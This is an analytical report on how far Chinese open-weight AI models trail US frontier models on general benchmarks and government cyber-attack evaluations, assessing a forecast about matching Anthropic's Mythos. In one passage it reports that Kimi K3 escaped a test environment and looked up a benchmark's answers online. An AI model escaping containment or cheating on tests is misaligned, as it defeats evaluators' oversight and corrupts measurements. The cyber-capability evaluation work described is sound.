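Outsiders cannot check some of CAISI's evaluation. CAISI built PortBench and had not published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are also private, so DeepSeek could not rerun tests that made up three-tenths of the weight. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. But keeping tests private prevents developers from training on them, and CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance rather than picking the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The cybersecurity gap is weaker evidence than the other two because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of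 the tasks.

Epoch's figures support CAISI on this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released four days before DeepSeek V4, led it on the index that April with 151.0. The frontier had first passed that level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months before Kimi K2.6. CAISI appears to have measured DeepSeek's model correctly, but Moonshot was some months closer to the frontier.

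### Shorter estimates from Epoch, Mozilla and SemiAnalysis

Epoch found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated a three-month lag for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months. The seven-month average is higher partly because it includes the early years, when Chinese developers were much further behind.

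The four-month figure looks low beside the other number in the same analysis. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 ECI points, which they compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. Gaps in scores and dates need not match exactly, because the frontier moves in jumps, but the difference is wide enough to put four months at the short end of what Epoch's data support. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model when Edwards and Emberson wrote, was five months behind when measured from the first frontier model to beat it, and about seven and a half months behind when measured by the trend line.

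Mozilla, Firefox's maker, reached a similar result from different data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's September report put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The report used results from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Length here is the time a human would need to do the task. If that length doubles about every four months, as scaling01 reports for software tasks, a lag of 4.4 months means open models can handle tasks slightly less than half as long as the best closed models can. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but anyone can repeat the calculation with METR's data.

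The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap between open and closed models shouldn't be measured with a single trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark is useful only for a time, because developers improve their models on it until it no longer distinguishes between them. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. In every era, a closed model jumps ahead and open models then catch up. Cloutier and colleagues find that each catch-up has taken half as long as the one before.

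This estimate is closer than the others to what Amodei forecast, because it measures how long followers took to match a particular leading model. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the firm chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste". The firm also counts a catch-up as complete when an open model matches the *first* closed model of the era, by which time closed developers have released better ones. The halving would suggest a quick match if Mythos Preview began a new era, but it is little help in predicting one if Mythos Preview was only a very good model of the agent era.

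### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks can change a model's estimated lag by a factor of three or more. On the same day in July, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where K3 ranked third in the world. According to scaling01, short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Unlike the ECI, that index doesn't weight its benchmarks by difficulty.

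Chinese developers have concentrated on coding. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

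An earlier CAISI evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, found a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but did worse at repairing real software than Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. The lag on individual skills can be longer than the average lag. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on its combined cyber score.

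Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models may be tuned more heavily than others, in which case its index understates the gap. Heavier tuning could explain why DeepSeek V4's results on public benchmarks differ from its results on CAISI's private ones, but the private tests could also have happened to cover what the model was bad at.

Other claims give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state's English-language newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had narrowed to about 3%, the smallest on record. Such a percentage is hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people chart AI progress, argues that equal gains in a benchmark score can represent very unequal gains in capability.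 On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a difference of six points, but GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many mistakes. The essay also criticises the ECI, whose evenly spaced points depend on the assumptions of its statistical model. Converting points into months avoids some of this problem, because it measures the gap by how long ago the leaders had the same score.

The size of the gap also depends on whether models are dated by release or by completion. In an online discussion titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is under two months*, one participant noted that Kimi K2.6 had come out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Someone replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, so the gap by completion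 date was about six months. That estimate also used a different American model, since the original calculation had deliberately excluded Mythos. But the objection applies to any American model released long after it was finished. American companies test for safety longer before they release, so comparing release dates probably makes China look a little closer than it is.

Commentators disagreed about how much K3 had narrowed the gap. The newsletter Interconnects judged that K3 had cut it from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score, 155.5, was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so a good model had arrived on schedule. Epoch's later score is almost two points higher, which puts K3 about six weeks ahead of the old trend and partly supports Interconnects.

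Late American releases and tuning to public tests both make the measured lag too short, and no obvious effect offsets them. For the spring and summer of 2026, a lag of five to eight months, with K3 at the short end and DeepSeek V4 at the long end, is therefore more likely than one of two to four months.

### From the lag to a date for matching Mythos

If followers trail the leaders by a constant *L* months, they match an ordinary leading model *L* months after its release. If the model is *J* points above the leaders' trend and both groups gain *g* points a month, followers need *L* + *J*/*g* months to match it. They need longer if they improve more slowly than the leaders.

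Epoch's table of 1 September has no score for Mythos Preview, so the size of its jump is uncertain. Anthropic published a score from its own version of the index, which is 159.2 according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score isn't directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic added many internal benchmarks, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Independent analysts have tried to convert the result. The analyst scaling01 estimated 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, and cites similar estimates of 161 from the writer Ramez Naam and 161.5 from the sceptical essay *How good is Mythos?* All three estimates relied on results that Anthropic had published, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

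The estimate of 161 may also be out of date. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, and the top scores have since risen. In July, scaling01 put Mythos one point above Claude Fable 5, which then scored 160. By September, Fable 5 scored 162.5. If Mythos's score rose by the same amount, it would be about 163.5 on the newer scale.

The frontier trend was at 159.5 on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A score of 161 would put the model about five or six weeks ahead of the trend, and a score of 163.5 would put it about three and a half months ahead. Both leads are shorter than its seven-month lead on Epoch's combined cyber score. Mythos was therefore a smaller advance in general ability than in cyber, and followers should need less time to match its general ability.

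With a pace of 14 points a year for everyone, the different lags lead to these dates for a match in general ability:

| Lag | If Mythos Preview scores 161 | If it scores 163.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (Edwards and Emberson, open models) | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| 5.1 months (Kimi K3, trend line) | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| 7 months (Epoch's average for China since 2023) | December 2026 | February 2027 |
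| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | January 2027 | March 2027 |

Seven of the eight dates fall between October 2026 and April 2027, the period Amodei's forecast covers. As a statement about general ability, the forecast was not especially bold, because anyone could have reached about the same range without inside knowledge by taking the usual lag and adding a little for Mythos.

Forecasts from the summer mostly agree with it. In July, scaling01 drew a separate trend line through the best Chinese models, which had been improving more slowly than the American ones, and extended it to 161. The analyst then did the same for the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Fortune (2026) reported that before K3 appeared, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

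| Forecast | Level to reach | Central date | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, April | "Mythos capabilities" | none given | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| scaling01, all Chinese models | ECI of 161 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| scaling01, Moonshot | ECI of 161 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| scaling01, Z.ai | ECI of 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
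| Analysts cited by Fortune | Claude Fable 5 | early 2027 | none given |

The forecasts for single companies are earlier because their lines are steeper. But scaling01 chose the two companies because they had improved fastest, and some of that speed was probably luck that won't last. The forecast for all Chinese models may be too late, because Kimi K3 scored well above the line and scaling01 had only its lower preliminary score. Starting from K3's present score and adding 14 points a year gives 161 by mid-October 2026 and 163.5 by late December. Starting from the line gives March. The results differ by up to five months because the first method assumes that K3's lead over earlier Chinese models will last, while the second assumes that the next models will fall back to the old trend.

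China does much better on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and China overtaking the United States late that year, while the lines for the ECI never cross. A forecaster who trusts the Artificial Analysis index should expect a Chinese model to match Mythos very soon, and may conclude that one already has.

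### The best Chinese score so far

Fortune called Kimi K3 a "Mythos-level model", months ahead of schedule. Moonshot was more modest. In its announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company said that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's scores support Moonshot's account:

| Model | Release | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |
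| Claude Mythos Preview (analysts' estimates) | 7 April 2026 | 161 to 163.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August update | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 |

As of 1 September 2026, no Chinese model on Epoch's index had reached the estimated level of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was 3.7 points below the lower estimate and about 6 points below the higher one, which is about three and five months of progress, respectively, at the frontier's pace. The margins of error overlap, and if the errors in the two scores are independent, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that K3 was really as good as Mythos Preview, using an estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview.

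On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steep slope like ARC-AGI's, the expected score would be 36% for K3 and 55% for a model rated 161. If the slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, the expected scores would be 45% and 52%. A user could easily miss the smaller difference in everyday work, which may be why some people who tried K3 thought it had caught up.

DeepSeek's August update scored six points higher than the April version that CAISI tested. The frontier trend rose about four points over the same months, so DeepSeek was gaining on it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was already in use in August, had no general score in Epoch's September table.

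There is less evidence from the autumn, and it points the other way. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests whether AI agents can prepare taxes to a professional standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none, and no Chinese model passed more than 1.6%. One tax test doesn't measure general ability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed only 3.2%. But Chinese developers had less chance to tune their models to this test than to well-known benchmarks, and their best models were much further behind on it than their ECI scores suggest.

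## How Chinese open-weight models did on cyber tests

On general tests, no Chinese model had reached the estimated level of Mythos Preview by September 2026. Chinese open-weight models were also well behind on cyber tests in July, but by December AISI had found that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about as good at attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The evidence that Chinese models match Mythos at writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most, is weaker and comes mostly from their developers.

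### Four to seven months behind in July

AISI made its first public estimate of the cyber lag in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from late April, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Both models attempted 70 of AISI's short tasks, a subset that allowed comparison with older models. They had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

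GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best models from four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the result mainly reflects work that a less experienced specialist could do. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones.

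The Chinese models did worse on AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI gave this result less weight than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

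The headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months across several fields.

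AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It did not publish those earlier tests, and outsiders cannot check whether the models tested then were as likely to be the best open-weight models available. The new estimate could also be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance.

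The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. A low price helps an attacker who can fail many times and keep trying, but only on tasks that the model can sometimes complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but this hardly affected the tests.

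GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched only American models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. If open models trailed Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, by the usual four to seven months, they would match it between early August and early November 2026. But if they also had to cover the seven months by which Epoch AI put Mythos Preview ahead of the old cyber trend, they would match it between March and June 2027, and Amodei's forecast could easily fail.

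### Kimi K3 and the gap in writing exploits

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, but far below the leading American models.

The institutes used ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview had stood out. The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and running arbitrary code, so a model can get a respectable score without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved full code execution, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an average score of 76.2% for the leading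 models and notes that the institutes did not name them.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | The Last Ones, average step | The Last Ones, completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | not reported | 21 of 41 | not reported | 6 of 10 |

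Kimi K3 had therefore not matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits three months after the announcement. But GPT-5.5 had achieved full code execution on only one or two of the same flaws, and the difference between that and Kimi K3's zero could easily be chance. Full code execution was the hardest part of Mythos's performance to match, and a model could score zero on it while being close to the other frontier models of April.

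Kimi K3 came much closer to Mythos on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 steps, just above the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed in AISI's April tests, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. If finishing The Last Ones even once counts as a match, Kimi K3 matched Mythos in July, sooner than the six to twelve months Amodei forecast. But it was much less reliable than the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners, which finished in six of ten attempts.

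From the one completion, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, given initial access and instructions to do so. An attacker with the weights can try as often as their hardware allows, but on a real network, nine failed attempts might alert someone before the tenth succeeded.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. That uncertainty doesn't affect the direct results, and the difference between 0 and 20 of 41 is too large to be chance.

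The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The comparison is therefore fair as a test of ability, but it overstates the difference for ordinary customers, who could not use the American models without those safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that those safeguards may also explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores, if Moonshot trained the model on answers from filtered American services.

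### GLM-5.3 and the claim that it crossed the threshold

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold set by Mythos. He repeated this on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), saying that it held "by all measures". If he is right, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview less than five months after its announcement, and Amodei's range of six to twelve months was too long.

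Z.ai's own figures support Lambert's view on finding flaws. On CyberGym, which tests that skill, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also beat Mythos 5 on this benchmark. Z.ai said the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago.

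But CyberGym no longer seems to separate the best models, since three leading ones scored within a point of each other. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2 on it while it was far behind the leaders on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was also uncertain from the start, so matching it on that skill is the less important half of Lambert's claim.

On writing exploits, Z.ai's figures show a large improvement but no match:

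| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.2, average of leading US models in July |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 | 157 of 898, Mythos Preview |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 | not reported |

In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved two-thirds as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview did in the same time. Given six hours, it still solved fewer than Mythos did in two. Mythos's total of 157 solved tasks includes only exploits that used the intended flaw, so if Z.ai also counted exploits of other flaws for GLM-5.3, the true gap is wider. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored about halfway between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. KIberblick interprets Z.ai's table similarly, describing GLM-5.3 as first-class at finding flaws but worse than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at completing the attack.

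Outside testing gives some reason to trust Z.ai's numbers. UK AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reports 24.4. The agreement makes it less likely that Z.ai used an unusually generous set-up, though it does not verify the new model's score of 54.4. A company wanting to exaggerate would also have been unlikely to publish a table in which its model loses to its American rivals on exploits.

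There is less independent evidence on GLM-5.3 than on Kimi K3. Lambert reports that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to produce a working exploit for Firefox, which shows that it can write an exploit for important software but not how often it succeeds. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. This seems to conflict with Lambert, who dates the match to August, though AISI's finding covers attacks on whole networks and not every cyber skill.

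By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had probably closed most, but not all, of the gap with Mythos Preview in writing exploits. Calling that a match "by all measures" is too strong. Lambert argued more broadly that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible damage. If GLM-5.3 was noticeably worse at turning flaws into attacks, a quiet September is weaker evidence of what would have happened with Mythos. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert grew less comfortable with the word "fine" and wrote that he is not a cyber expert, but he still largely stood by his view.

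Even with its weights published, GLM-5.3 is too large for most laptops. It has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which may be less capable than the version Z.ai tested. Criminal groups and small companies can rent suitable machines, but the hardware is expensive for an amateur working alone.

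### Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of general text. Much of this stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

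Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

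Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company measured the effect. Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other open models:

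| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The reduction was small compared with the improvement over Kimi K3, and the real effect may have been close to zero. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The percentages would fit a test two or four times as long equally well, and the effect would then be more credible.

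Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to reconcile with the security tasks that Moonshot found in its reinforcement learning mix. But the model kept most of its cyber skill after those tasks were removed, so that skill probably comes mostly from general coding ability. Anthropic said the same of Mythos. If both companies are right, a developer can't remove much cyber skill without also making the model worse at programming.

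Removing data does make an ability harder to get back. If a model is only trained to refuse, a user who undoes the refusals gets the full ability at once, whereas a model that never learned something has to be taught it. Anyone with security data and enough computing power could still teach it, and in this case they would have little left to teach.

Moonshot also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company's principle permits an open model of any strength as long as a closed one is stronger. The models that anyone can download may therefore keep getting more capable even if Moonshot always follows it.

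The version trained without the removal may matter as much to Amodei's forecast as the released one, because he spoke of what Chinese developers would be able to do. In October, Moonshot had a somewhat stronger model than the one it published, at least by its own test, and that model counts toward the forecast even if it is never released.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test is not comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41 on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's test must be considerably easier. Kimi K3 solved 33% of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require arbitrary code execution, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41. The hints, the choice of flaws or the scoring could explain the difference. The rise from 33% to 81% is good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits far better than Kimi K3, but it does not show whether the new model had matched Mythos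 Preview.

### AISI's comparison with Mythos 5

AISI published its own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December. By then The Last Ones was too easy for the best models, and the institute had built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three of them and found that the two models performed similarly.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. Both models used the same software and tools and had no internet connection. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online, so isolation was a sensible precaution. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's service supplied it.

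The Doing Life range simulates a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network without any passwords and can reach only a deliberately vulnerable website. The machines behind the site have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Zero Energy is harder still because AISI did not plant any route through it, and a security review found no known way in.

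| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life, completed | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step of 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced, completed | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy, completed | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro finished one more attempt on each of the first two ranges, which is no evidence that it was better. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their totals over ten attempts would differ about four times in five. One model could still be considerably better than the other, because three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that the models are similar, since it also counts progress in failed attempts, and it differs by only one step on Doing Life. Faisal reports that average progress on the advanced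 range was comparable too.

Both models always fail Zero Energy, so it cannot rank them, but it does show how far the frontier had moved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and notes that a set-up error had given the model a head start. Even allowing for that help, 12 successes in 12 attempts against none in 12 is a wide gap between the newest closed models and the best open one.

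AISI concluded from the failures that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. The failures don't quite prove this, because a model that succeeded one time in five would still fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, but a break-in costs more than that because most attempts failed. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, one success, counting the failures, would cost about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced range. Failed runs may have cost more, since a model that does not finish can keep going until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. These sums are still small compared with a skilled attacker's wages.

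Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI did not need to alter the model or bypass its safeguards. Moonshot had relied on removing data to limit misuse, but this did not keep the model below Mythos 5 on the ranges. The finding is consistent with Moonshot's promise about the absolute frontier, because the GPT-6 Astra models were clearly ahead, but it shows how little that promise restricts. Anyone could download a model about as capable of attacking a network as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users.

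The new ranges have more defences than The Last Ones but still no active defenders. Both Doing Life ranges contain a planted route, and none of the three uses cloud services, which many companies depend on.

AISI did not test exploit development, which is the more serious omission for assessing the forecast. A model can get through a company network by combining known weaknesses, without writing the kind of browser exploit that Mythos Preview excelled at. These skills can be uneven within a single model. GLM-5.3, for example, led one cyber benchmark but trailed badly on another.

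### From Mythos 5 back to Mythos Preview

Amodei's forecast was about Mythos Preview, but AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. AISI's summary and Faisal's fuller account include no other models in the direct comparison, and neither reports a run of Mythos Preview on the new ranges, which AISI built after testing that model in April. Any match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview is therefore inferred from the comparison with Mythos 5.

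Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved modestly on Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so it is fairly safe to infer that a model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks is at least about as good as Mythos Preview. The remaining doubt comes mainly from the small number of attempts. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower would allow a more direct comparison, because AISI has Mythos Preview's results on both.

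The table counts elapsed time from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Months after Mythos Preview | Months after Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro released | late April | less than 1 | before Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.2 released | June | 2 to 3 | less than 1 either way |
| Kimi K3 released | 16 July | 3.3 | 1.2 |
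| Kimi K3 weights due | by 27 July | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 launched | 14 August | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.3 weights published | 28 August | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro released | 23 October | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights due | by 4 November | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| AISI's results published | 8 December | 8.0 | 6.0 |

AISI measured a lag of about four and a half months from Mythos 5 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. But a lag should be measured from the first model to reach a given level. If Mythos Preview was already nearly as good as Mythos 5, the leaders reached that level in April and the lag was closer to six and a half months. Both figures are within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Counting from the end of Anthropic's training in February would give eight months or more, which overstates the lag.

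Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six days after the six-month mark from Amodei's interview, and its weights were due less than two weeks later. His range therefore looks right for network attacks, with the match arriving near its early end. The match also came sooner than the slower projection from July, which gave open models until at least March 2027 to cover the extra seven months of Mythos's jump. Either open models improved faster than the old trend, or the jump was smaller for network attacks than for exploits. Both are plausible, since Moonshot improved its model a great deal in three months without building a new one from scratch, and much of Epoch's seven-month estimate came from exploit benchmarks.

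Outside testers last compared Chinese and leading American models directly on writing exploits in July, when Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Developers' figures since then suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview and that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly on Kimi K3. The British and American institutes have run ExploitBench on one Moonshot model. If they ran it on Kimi K3.1 Pro under the same conditions, they could settle most of the remaining question before Amodei's twelve months end in April 2027.

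## Why the lag is months: chips, distillation and shared methods

Amodei argues that the lag is months because China has too few advanced chips to lead in AI but copies enough from American models to stay close. There is good evidence that Chinese companies copied on a large scale, but much less about how much they gained from it. Falling training costs could produce a similar lag without any copying. Chinese companies also reportedly used advanced chips in other countries, a practice the United States began to restrict in November 2026. The new rule will probably lengthen the lag, but mostly after Amodei's forecast period ends in April 2027.

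### Amodei's argument in July 2026

Amodei explained his reasoning in a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, shortly after the release of Kimi K3. His argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei argued that it "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would normally allow. Amodei thinks it can bring them to "within a few months" of American companies, but not level with them.

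By Amodei's account, a shortage of chips keeps China behind, but distillation limits the gap to months instead of years. He wrote this three months after his forecast, so it may not be how he arrived at six to twelve months. He also gave a shorter lag, "a few months", than he had in the spring, perhaps because Kimi K3 had just come out.

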